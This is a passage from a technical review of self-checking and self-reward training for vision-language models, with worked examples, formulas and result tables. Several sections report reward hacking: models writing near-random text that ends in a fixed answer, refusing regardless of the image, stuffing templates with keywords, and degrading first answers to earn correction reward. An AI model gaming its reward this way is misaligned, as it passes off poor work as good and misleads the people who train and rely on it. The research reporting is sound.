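A higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model reads 40 from the March bar with an entropy of 0.4, and the entropy rises to 1.4 when the bar is hidden. With α at 0.6, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.2. Another model guesses 60 because March was a sale month. Its entropy is 0.3 with the bar and 0.35 without it, so its score is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27. VAUQ therefore rates the reading as more likely to be correct, even though the guess has lower entropy.

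Park and colleagues tested this on ViLP and reported results separately for its ordinary images and for those that contradict common knowledge. Their metric is AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one, so 50% is chance.

| Score | Ordinary images, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Contradictory images, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Contradictory images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
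|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 83.2 | 68.4 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| Image-information score alone | 60.9 | 56.5 | 75.2 | 63.0 |
| Both (VAUQ) | 83.6 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 60.1 |

Entropy was worse than chance on images that contradicted common knowledge, where a model that ignores the image can be confidently wrong. The combined score worked on both kinds of image. On ViLP as a whole, it reached 77.0% for LLaVA and 64.1% for Qwen. Asking the models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100 gave 56.3% and 55.3%. With LLaVA, VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 13.6 seconds for a method that samples several answers.

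VAUQ's advantage was smaller with newer models. For InternVL3.5-8B on ViLP, the sampling method scored 67.4% and VAUQ 65.2%. VAUQ requires no training, but it needs some labelled validation data to set α and the share of hidden patches, which were chosen separately for each dataset. The settings transfer to some extent. On CVBench, a test of spatial relations and counting, LLaVA scored 72.3% with settings from another dataset and 73.2% with its own.

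VAUQ is better suited to catching language shortcuts than perception errors. A model that misreads the March bar as 60 has still relied on the image. Hiding the bar would make the model less certain, so VAUQ would treat the wrong reading as well supported, or "grounded" in the paper's terms.

### Can training teach a model to check itself?

MOTIVE's results suggest that training can improve a model's verdicts. In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model detects its errors and how often it fixes them. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 solutions in which GPT-4o, given the right answers in advance, worked through a problem, checked its work and corrected mistakes. The model then wrote its own solutions, a stronger VLM ranked them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the better ones. Qian and colleagues call this second stage reinforcement learning, although DPO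 learns from ranked pairs.

| Measure | Untrained (%) | After GPT-4o's examples (%) | After DPO as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on its own work | 39.9 | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| Errors detected | 48.2 | 61.9 | 69.2 |
| Wrong answers changed to right | 10.2 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 57.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 |

The fully trained model detected 69% of its errors. Since 69% of its verdicts were correct overall, it must also have accepted about 69% of its correct work. If it reviewed 1,000 chart readings at these rates, 200 of them wrong, it would accept 552 correct readings and 62 wrong ones. The share of wrong readings would fall from 20% of the original set to about 10% of those accepted, but the model would also reject 248 correct readings.

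The model detected errors far more often than it fixed them. Copying GPT-4o's examples also made it change more correct answers to wrong ones, and DPO only partly reversed this. The figures cover mistakes of every kind, so the model may have improved at catching faulty calculations but not misread images.

The model tended to confirm its earlier answer when it checked its work by solving the problem again. When it instead assumed the answer was wrong and looked for a contradiction, its verdicts were more balanced but less accurate overall. Qian and colleagues used both methods in the training examples.

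A model can also check its search results rather than the image. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions that require both an image and a web search, such as how long the eggs of a pictured bird take to hatch. After each search, the agent marks every result as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 is given the reference answer and marks the same results. If the agent's final answer is correct, it earns extra reward when its marks agree with GPT-5's. The agent does not use GPT-5 after training.

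With 5,000 training questions, the agent trained with self-checking reached 65.3% accuracy on questions like those in training, compared with 56.4% for a version trained without it. The share of questions on which the agent searched fell from 80.3% to 61.4%. Rewarding the agent for writing good search queries without penalizing unnecessary searches led it to search on 97.6% of questions.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to filter text. But the agent doesn't check whether it identified the bird correctly. If it mistakes one species for another, a page about the wrong species will look useful because it answers the agent's search query.

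### Better checking or better first answers?

A trained model's final accuracy can rise because it detects and fixes more mistakes or because it makes fewer to begin with. Only the first kind of improvement is evidence that a model can correct itself.

The formula for revision gives a rough estimate of how much of SVSR's improvement comes from better revision rather than better first answers. Suppose the model's first answers are right 58% of the time, and the rates in Qian and colleagues' table are shares of the initially wrong and initially right answers. Revision would then add about 3.6 points to the untrained model's accuracy and 8.0 points to the trained model's. That 4.4-point difference is close to the 4.6-point rise on the benchmarks, so better revision could explain almost all of the rise. But if the untrained model didn't revise its benchmark answers at all, the trained model's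 first answers would be right only about 53% of the time, less often than before training. The main results give only final accuracy, so neither possibility is certain.

It is harder to tell how much of MOTIVE's 8-point gain comes from better checking. Zhu and colleagues report that GRPO without the checking losses gives the same accuracy as the untrained model, to two decimal places, on all five datasets and for all three models. Training on gold answers would be very unlikely to leave all 15 scores unchanged, so these figures can't rule out that some of the gain comes from better answers. The improvement in MOTIVE's accept-or-retry decisions is more direct evidence of better checking.

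Sathish and colleagues' comparisons suggest that learning to filter improved more than their agent's filtering. An agent trained with the search penalty but no filtering scored 59.9% and 57.0% on two datasets. It scored 60.6% and 58.3% when GPT-5, without the gold answers, filtered the queries and search results during the test. The agent that learned to filter for itself scored 64.2% and 64.1%. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, but its filtering added only about a point, so better filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 4 to 7 points. Learning to recognise useful results may also have taught the agent to search and answer better.

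Training can make a model seem better at correcting itself by making its first answers worse. Tripathy and Krishnan saw this in an early version of their system. They had made training examples by shifting true boxes at random and showing how to move them back. During GRPO, the model began to produce poor first boxes that resembled the shifted ones, which left more to correct. The problem went away when they built the examples from the model's own errors instead.

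*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026) presents a training method designed to avoid rewarding early mistakes. If a model misreads the March bar as 60, then corrects itself and answers 200 dollars, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the whole solution more likely, including the misreading. The new method randomly excludes the early part of a solution from the update, so training favours the recovery. It also starts some attempts from stored failures to give the model a wider range of mistakes to correct. The paper reports substantially higher accuracy than standard reinforcement learning on images unlike those in training, and attributes the gain to effective self-reflection.

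## What happens when a mistaken self-judge trains the model?

In GRPO, one wrong score changes the update for every answer in the group. Suppose the policy answers the umbrella question four times. One answer is a bare "200 dollars". Another reaches 200 dollars with a fluent explanation. The other two are just as fluent but misread the March bar as 60 and reach 300 dollars. A judge that favours fluency gives the bare answer 0 and the other three 1.

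| Answer | Fluency judge's score | Resulting advantage | Correct score | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars, terse | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 200 dollars, fluent | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 300 dollars, fluent | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 300 dollars, fluent | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Correct scores would make both right answers more likely and both misreadings less likely. The fluency judge's scores instead make one right answer much less likely and the other three answers slightly more likely. The advantages of the two right answers add up to −1.15 and those of the two misreadings to +1.15, so on balance the update favours the misreading.

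The judge would make the same mistake on other charts. The misread values would differ from chart to chart, but the answers would all share the fluent style, so training would reinforce that style most consistently.

### Rewards from agreement

A developer without gold answers can avoid asking for verdicts by rewarding answers that agree with one another. Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, gave one model two roles. A Proposer writes a question about an unlabelled image, and a Solver answers it five times. Each role trains its own small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, while the original model stays frozen. Apart from a penalty for long responses, the Solver's reward for an answer is

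$$r_i = p(y_i)^{0.7}$$

where p(y_i) is the share of the five answers that match it. The Proposer's reward depends on H, the entropy of the five answers:

$$r_{\text{prop}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(H-0.90)^2}{2 \times 0.35^2}\right)$$

The Proposer's reward is highest when the Solver is moderately unsure. If three of the five answers to the umbrella question are 300 dollars, which is wrong, and two are 200, which is right, each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.70 and each right one gets 0.53. The Proposer gets 0.81 for this question, compared with 0.04 for one on which all five answers agree. It therefore learns to ask questions that divide the Solver, and on these questions agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

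Thawakar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 images, mostly charts and diagrams. The model's scores rose on all eight benchmarks, by 1.3 points on average and by 2.7 on questions about charts. When they rewarded only answers that matched the majority, the average fell by about 0.4 points. Training all the model's weights instead of the adapters also erased the gain. They attribute this to the Solver overfitting to its early biases.

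He, Huang and colleagues, in *VisPlay*, use a similar pair of roles, a Questioner and a Reasoner, and train both with GRPO. The Reasoner answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If c is the share of answers that match the label, the Questioner earns

$$r_{\text{unc}} = 1 - |2c - 1|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward peaks when exactly half the answers agree. The Reasoner then trains on questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75, earning 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

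He and colleagues report that the average over seven benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 47.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.4 to 48.6 for the 7B version and from 43.6 to 45.7 for MiMo-VL-7B. Some of these averages don't match the individual scores printed beside them. MiMo-VL's seven scores average 52.4 before training and 51.3 after. The 3B model's gains are large, but about 44% of them come from a single yes-or-no hallucination test.

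VisPlay and EvoLMM make little difference on newer models. Heakl and colleagues, whose own method computes answers with programs, compared the two on three sizes of Qwen3-VL and ten benchmarks. VisPlay changed the average score by between −0.23 and +0.26 points, and EvoLMM raised it by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

### When the majority is wrong

Agreement is a good reward only if the most common answer tends to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples misreads the image with probability q. The majority is wrong with probability

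$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

With q at 0.3, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, so voting removes almost half the errors. With q at 0.6, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. More samples widen the gap, and with 25 the error rates are 2% and 85%.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more frequent, which increases its share of the next vote. If an update raises q, the probability of the wrong answer, from 0.6 to 0.7, the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the model's most likely answer eventually drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is right.

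The example is harsh because all the misreadings agree. If 60% of the samples were wrong but split evenly among three different values, each would get 20% of the votes and the right answer would usually win with 40%. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this into a condition. If no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of the wrong answers, none can make up more than 1/L of all answers. Any answer with a larger share must therefore be right, given enough samples to measure the shares.

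They estimated L by drawing the same data as charts in eight styles and asking three open VLMs the same question about each chart. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75% agreement. Most of the range that VisPlay keeps for training lies below that threshold.

Another model estimated that the share of correct labels in He and colleagues' experiment fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third, as the questions became harder. Yet the Reasoner's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 39% before training to 49% after the third round, so the wrong labels didn't stop it from improving over this short run.

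### Collapse in text models

Longer training runs can end badly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B text model on mathematics problems. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those whose answer matched the majority. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems was essentially the same as that of a model trained with gold answers.

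On the third and hardest set, called DAPO, accuracy rose at the same rate at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the gold-trained model kept improving. As accuracy collapsed, the self-reward jumped, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. This was an easier way to raise the reward, since every solution then matched the majority answer. The same collapse occurred on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

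*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a 3B model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the top speed of a wheel. Both responses earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three more text models.

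Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in several ways. They could tell when to stop training by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the training set. Training on the easiest third of the problems also kept the model improving for longer, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other. Taking all the labels from the original model, so that they stayed fixed, kept training stable with similar accuracy.

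### Evidence from vision-language models

Few studies have measured this directly in VLMs, and most compare a model before and after training instead of following it through a long run. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a VLM on the answer it gave most often across the different drawings of each chart. Accuracy fell in all five runs, by varying amounts. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the chosen answers, so this isn't a test of GRPO. Earlier work with the same kind of training on natural images had reported gains. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that rewarding agreement concentrates the errors, and that agreement is informative only while errors are spread out.

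Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, in *When Models Judge Themselves*. They trained six VLMs in two ways, with majority-vote rewards and with a method that adds a judge. The table shows each model's average accuracy across two sets of visual mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Agreement and frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 9.80 | 6.90 | 13.85 |
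| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.85 | 20.20 | 23.05 |
| InternVL3-8B | 22.20 | 23.25 | 26.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.90 | 38.65 | 41.15 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 43.20 | 42.70 | 45.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.60 | 49.25 | 51.90 |

Majority voting made three of the six models worse, including the weakest and the strongest, so general ability doesn't predict which models benefit. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It scores each solution for correctness, reasoning and consistency with the image, and the method multiplies the answer's share of the votes by a factor based on that score. Limits on the factor keep the judge from overruling the vote completely. If the wrong answer, 300 dollars, gets three of five votes and the right answer, 200 dollars, gets two, the right answer ranks first only if its factor is more than 1.5 times the wrong answer's.

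This is some of the best evidence for self-judging. On one set of geometry problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over five benchmarks from 34.6 to 37.9 without any gold answers, while GRPO with gold answers reached 37.7. On two other training sets, it came within 0.7 points of the gold-trained model. Contrary to EvoLMM's results, rewarding answers by their share of the votes, without the judge, raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the all-or-nothing majority reward raised it by 1.8.

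*RISE* (2026) reports that self-training of a VLM became unstable in its later stages without a separate check on the quality of the questions and labels. Yao and colleagues found that VLMs exploited imperfect rewards in other ways. Some models refused requests regardless of the image, and others filled a template with keywords that earned reward. Larger models and rewards that took the answer into account reduced these behaviours but didn't eliminate them.

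### Six rewards for audio-visual models

A self-reward could also be designed to make a model use the right evidence. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) tested this with models that take sound as well as images. A model asked which instrument is playing should answer from the sound. But in ordinary clips the instrument on screen is usually the one playing, so the model can answer from the picture and still earn full reward.

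To separate the two, they took pairs of clips that shared a question but had different answers, and swapped their sound and images to make all four combinations. They measured how much each swap changed the model's preference between the two answers. If E_A is the average effect of swapping the sound and E_V that of swapping the image, the image's share of the influence is

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

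For a question about sound, this should be 0. It was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, so the picture affected the answers about as much as the sound did.

They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with six reward designs. All six rewarded correct answers and the right format, and four added a score for the model's written description of the clip. The two starting models had shares of 0.48 and 0.55.

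| Design | What earns the extra reward | Change in the image's share |
|---|---|---|
| Graded description | A high score for the description from an external model | +0.019 |
| Description gain | Improving the answer of a frozen model that has only the description | −0.002 |
| Description and answer | A right answer from the description alone, combined with a right answer from the policy | +0.005 |
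| Yes-or-no check | A verdict, from a model with the sound or the frames, that the description is accurate and sufficient | Inconclusive |
| Accuracy and format only | Nothing | +0.003 |
| Accuracy and format, with swapped clips in the training data | Nothing | −0.021 |

None of the designs removed the shortcut. Only the first and last changes were clearly different from zero, and the last was less than a tenth of what a different kind of training achieved. Of the four description rewards, only the yes-or-no check gives the judge the original evidence, but Ma and Lin tested it on 31 questions instead of 65, and 31 is too few to tell whether it worked.

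The second and third designs resemble Vision-SR1, which also rewards a description for leading to the right answer. This reward doesn't require the model to use the audio. If a cello appears in the video, the model can write that it hears a cello. In an ordinary clip this is true, so a judge reading the description answers correctly and the description is rewarded. The graded score also biased the model toward describing the image, because it weighted the sound and image descriptions equally but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often.

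Ma and Lin considered a more direct reward for answers that changed when the sound changed but not when the image changed. They dropped it after checking four responses to each of 179 questions, because none of the responses would have received it. Once the model had written out its reasoning, its preferred answer depended far more on that text than on the clip.

Training directly on the answers to swapped clips did work. If the picture showed a cello and the sound was a trumpet, the label for a question about sound was the answer for the trumpet. On questions held back for the final test, this cut the image's share by 59.9%, and the improvement lasted through 8,274 further steps of GRPO.

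The judges in this study were external or frozen models, so it didn't test a policy judging itself. The changes were also small, and 1,000 steps may be too few to show the full effect of a reward. The results are better evidence that such rewards fail to remove a shortcut than that they create one.

### When wrong rewards still help

Training may tolerate imperfect rewards because each update combines the gradients (the directions in which each question would change the model's weights) from a whole batch of questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied text models on mathematics problems and found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless wrong labels on other questions push in the same direction.

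Random errors show why. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε. If the judge flips 30% of scores, correct scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 become 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 on average. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.2 but keep their signs, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

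Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them by a rule. The rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so it favored shorter responses, the opposite of the fluency judge's preference. They estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the one from gold answers, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means the update moves away from the gold direction.

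| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Sampling error puts some estimates slightly above 1.) The majority vote scored 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones.

*RISE* argues that majority labels help on average when they are right more often than wrong. The table shows that this isn't enough. With the length rule at 20%, four-fifths of the rewards were right, but the update had little in common with the correct one. The errors must also be specific to individual questions, so that they cancel across a varied batch. Larger batches don't help when errors share a direction, because those errors grow as fast as the useful signal. A shared bias can still be mild. A learned reward model with consistent preferences scored 0.982.

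Even when majority rewards produce good updates, the resulting model can be worse than one trained with gold rewards. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps of training raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. Single-answer accuracy differed much less, rising by 23.7 points with majority rewards and 26.2 with gold. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned and accumulated faster than random errors would. These runs were far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

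They did not test VLMs, which probably make both kinds of error. A blurred label on one chart causes an error that probably won't recur. But the preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found in GPT-4o affects comparisons about every kind of image, and so would a habit of expecting high sales in a sale month. A developer can look for such patterns by checking a few hundred of the judge's verdicts against gold answers. If the wrong verdicts mostly favour one kind of answer, adding similar questions won't average out the bias.

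## Does giving the judge tools make self-reward more reliable?

A judge biased toward reading high sales in a sale month will repeat its mistake on every similar chart. A tool can supply evidence that doesn't depend on this bias. For example, a program that measures pixels will find the top of the March bar at 40 whether or not March is a sale month. But if the judge misreads the bar as 60 and only uses Python to multiply 60 by 5, the result will confirm the wrong answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, distinguishes tools that expose evidence, such as cropping and text recognition, from tools that test whether something is correct.

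### One model in two roles

Liu and colleagues designed Agent0-VL to use tools both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. They built one version on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and another on Qwen3-VL-8B. Each version uses the same weights for both the Solver and the Verifier, and the prompt determines which role is active.

At each step, the Solver either writes some reasoning or calls a tool, for example to run Python code or crop the image. The tool's output goes into the context for the next step.

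The Verifier then reviews the solution step by step. It receives each step with its context and any tool output, and it can call tools of its own. For each step, it returns a score from −1 to 1 for correctness, a confidence from 0 to 1, a critique of at most two sentences, and a flag for whether it checked the step with a tool. It is prompted to rely on tool evidence and to give high confidence only when the tool output and the text agree.

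These outputs determine the reward for step t:

$$r_{\text{proc}}^{(t)} = \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r(\text{tool}_t) + \text{score}_t \cdot \text{conf}_t - \beta_{\text{div}} D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term rewards correct tool results, with weight λ_tool. The second is the Verifier's verdict, scaled by its confidence. D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and subtracting it discourages the two roles' distributions from diverging.

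If the confidence is below 0.7, the Verifier writes a repair instruction and the Solver redoes the step. To discourage unnecessary repairs, the method subtracts a cost C:

$$r_t = r_{\text{proc}}^{(t)} - g_t\, C, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(0.7 - \text{conf}_t)}}$$

The gate g_t is close to 1 when confidence is well below 0.7 and close to 0 when it is well above, and κ controls how sharply it switches. The total for a solution adds up the step rewards, discounting later ones by a factor γ, and includes a reward for the final outcome, with weight α:

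$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{final}} + r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

GRPO then trains the model on these totals. Because the roles share their weights, each update also changes the Verifier that will judge the next batch.

### How a confident false verdict gets through

Suppose the Solver misreads the March bar as 60 and has Python multiply it by 5. The Verifier runs the same code and also gets 300. The tool's output matches the text, which meets the prompt's condition for high confidence, so the Verifier gives the step a score of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9.

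Liu and colleagues set the repair penalty at 0.05 but give no values for λ_tool, β_div or κ. Assume that these are 0.5, 0.1 and 10, that the correct multiplication earns a tool reward of 1, and that D_KL is 0.2. Then:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1.29$$

The gate is about 0.12, so the repair penalty subtracts only 0.006 and the step's reward is 1.28. The table compares this verdict with two others on the same step.

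| Verdict on the misread step | Score | Confidence | Step reward | Triggers a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident approval | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.28 | No |
| Hesitant approval | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Confident rejection | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.34 | No |

Scaling by confidence reduces the harm from a false verdict when the Verifier's confidence is low, but it does little when confidence is high, and here the tool has raised it. If the Verifier had cropped the March bar and read 40, it would have reached the third verdict. The published algorithm also triggers repairs only when confidence is low, so a step that the Verifier rejects with high confidence loses reward but isn't repaired.

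GRPO can magnify small differences between verdicts. Suppose three one-step solutions read the bar as 60 and a fourth reads it correctly as 40. The Verifier approves all four with a score of 0.9, but with a confidence of 0.90 for the misreadings and 0.85 for the correct reading. The rewards differ by less than 0.05, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each misreading has an advantage of +0.58 and the correct reading has −1.73.

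### What Agent0-VL achieved

The 7B version averaged 65.6 on seven benchmarks, a 12.5% relative gain over the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 58.3. The 8B version's average rose from 70.3 to 74.6. Fine-tuning the 7B model to use tools while solving problems, without the rest of the method, raised its average only to 59.5.

Liu and colleagues also report that the model's average score rose steadily over three rounds of training, from 57.3 to 60.5, 63.6 and 65.5. These averages cover eight benchmarks instead of seven. The untrained model scores 58.6 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, in the main comparison, but 50.6 in the comparison of rounds. The first trained version scored 53.7, which is about five points below the first of those scores and three above the second.

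Three rounds may also be too few to reveal the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw in text models after 400 to 600 steps. At the reported batch size, one pass through Agent0-VL's 40,000 reinforcement learning problems takes only about 156 steps.

The Verifier can also work as a process reward model for other VLMs. When it chose the best of eight solutions, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3% (relative) across five models. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from 64.4 to 69.1. The starting scores match those for single answers, so some of the gain may come from having eight solutions to choose from. The Verifier also chose better solutions than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did in the same role, which is better evidence that it helps. Majority voting would be a harder baseline, since it usually beat self-selection in tests by Wu and colleagues.

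### How much of the gain comes from tools?

To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 7B model. HallusionBench tests whether a model is misled by visual illusions and deceptive context, and ChartQA tests how well it answers questions about charts.

| Version | Mathematics (four benchmarks) | HallusionBench | ChartQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
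| Full system | 59.4 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 61.1 |
| Without repair | 57.5 | 71.6 | 86.1 | 57.9 |
| Without tools | 53.1 | 67.5 | 86.2 | 54.7 |
| Supervised training only | 51.8 | 65.8 | 85.4 | 52.5 |
| Untrained model | 50.3 | 65.0 | 83.5 | 50.6 |

Removing the tools reduced the full system's average gain in mathematics from 9.1 points to 2.8, but its gain on ChartQA only from 3.8 to 2.7. This is consistent with the tools helping mostly with calculation, but the 5.4-point drop on HallusionBench is evidence that they also helped with perception.

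But this version had no tools for solving or for judging, so the 6.3-point difference could come entirely from the Solver losing its tools. To isolate the effect on judging, the researchers would have to remove only the Verifier's tools. The paper defines evaluation hallucination and offers tools as the remedy, but it doesn't report how often the Verifier approves false steps, with or without tools. It does include an example in which the Verifier catches the Solver misinterpreting a "blind spot" in a geometry problem.

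The table also gives some support to text-only self-judging. The version without tools beat supervised training alone on all four measures, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so any evaluation hallucinations didn't cancel the benefit of reinforcement learning.

*AJ-Bench* (2026) tested tools for judging more directly. It compared judges with and without tools, using the same underlying model in each comparison, and found that tools improved their performance by about 13 percentage points. The judges assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks involving web searches, databases and office programs. A judge can often check this by opening the file or running the query, which is easier than reading the value of an unlabelled bar in a chart.

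In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for images and documents to crop images and retrieve pages before giving a verdict. It improved by an average of 16.2% on benchmarks for reward models. This work is closer to visual self-reward, but the training improved both the judge's verdicts and its use of tools, so the tools may not account for the whole gain. The judge was also a separate reward model, not a policy scoring itself.

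### Is the reward really internal?

Liu and colleagues describe Agent0-VL as trained "entirely from zero external rewards", without human annotation or external reward models, but this is true of at most the last stage of training.

The first stage was supervised training on about 200,000 worked solutions, including examples of how to verify and repair a step. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, both much stronger than the 7B model, generated the solutions, so the Verifier first learned to judge by imitating stronger models. Another model filtered out inconsistent solutions, and people checked about 10,000 samples.

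The researchers then ran two epochs (passes through the data) of reinforcement learning with "externally defined correctness signals" to keep the later training stable, followed by one epoch of self-rewarding reinforcement learning. Comparing the full system with supervised training alone doesn't separate the effects of these two stages, so some of the 7.6-point difference in mathematics could come from the external signals. The total reward also includes the final outcome, and the paper doesn't explain how the model scores this without a gold answer.

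The training and test questions may also overlap. The questions used for reinforcement learning came partly from MathVerse, MathVista, WeMath and ChartQA, which are four of the seven test benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the test questions from training. But the 7B model gained an average of 7.0 points on these four benchmarks and 7.5 on the other three, so overlap probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The largest gain, from 25.1 to 37.3, was on MathVision, which isn't among the listed training sources.

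### Checking facts before computing answers

Heakl and colleagues' September 2026 system, VQS, uses a model to extract facts from an image but never to judge a whole answer. Fixed programs use those facts to write questions and compute the answers.

A copy of the model, called the parser, first turns the image into a structured record. For a chart, the record lists each category with its printed and numeric values. For a photograph, it lists objects and their attributes, positions and relations. One of 70 types of template then uses the record to generate a question and compute the answer. If the umbrella chart's record has March at 40 and February at 25, the question can be how much higher March is than February, and the answer is 15.

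Each question has to pass three checks before it enters the training data:

- The parser, now acting as a checker, looks at the image and answers yes or no to every claim behind the answer, such as "March is 40". One "no" removes the question.
- The same model tries the question four times without the image. If it is right more than half the time, the question is too easy to guess.
- The model about to be trained tries the question eight times. It has to be right at least once but not every time, because otherwise GRPO has nothing to compare.

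The parser also learns from the checker. It writes four records for each image, and the checker scores each record by the share of its claims that it can confirm. The parser trains on the highest-scoring record if that record clearly beats the average. This could teach the parser to write records that score higher without reading images better. Heakl and colleagues therefore compared its records with human annotations, and agreement (measured by F1, which combines precision and completeness) rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams.

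In the human check, about 6% of VQS labels were wrong, compared with 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of model-judge labels. VQS kept fewer of the 500 questions (380, compared with 460 for majority vote and 454 for the model judge), but all three methods kept between 350 and 375 correct answers, so VQS removed most of the errors without losing many useful questions.

Training on these questions raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average over ten benchmarks from 59.22 to 62.40, while the best competing method gained 1.01 points. The 4B and 8B models gained 2.32 and 2.43 points. Without the checker, the 2B model reached only 60.9. This comparison isolates the benefit of checking, which Agent0-VL's experiments don't do. Using an untrained parser to supply the records hurt the 2B model more. Its average fell to 58.0, below where it started, although 87% of the computed answers were right.

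One example shows why correct computation isn't enough. The question asked for the sum of the three highest values in a chart of spending as a percentage of GDP. The parser's record listed 4.8 for each of its last three years, and the program correctly added these values to get 14.4. The checker reread the three values as about 5.4 each, so the system discarded the question.

The example also shows that these checks can't reveal a missing value, because they cover only the values listed in the record. The record stopped at 2023, but the chart continued to 2030 and reached 5.9. If the parser had read the values up to 2023 correctly, every claim in the record would have been true, but the answer would still have been wrong.

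### When the checker shares the parser's weights

The parser and checker are the same model, so they may misread an image in the same way. Heakl and colleagues tested the checker on 1,170 of the parser's claims and on 247 traps, in which they had changed a number or a label. It rejected 244 of the traps, so it doesn't just approve everything it is given.

The model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to catch than planted ones. The checker accepted 94.4% of the parser's claims, but in a human check only 87.6% of the trained parser's claims were correct. If both figures applied to the same claims, 12.4% would be false and the checker would have rejected at most 5.6%, so it would have missed more than half of the parser's errors. It caught almost 99% of the planted ones. This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different records, but it fits Jin and colleagues' finding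 that medical VLMs are lenient towards their own errors.

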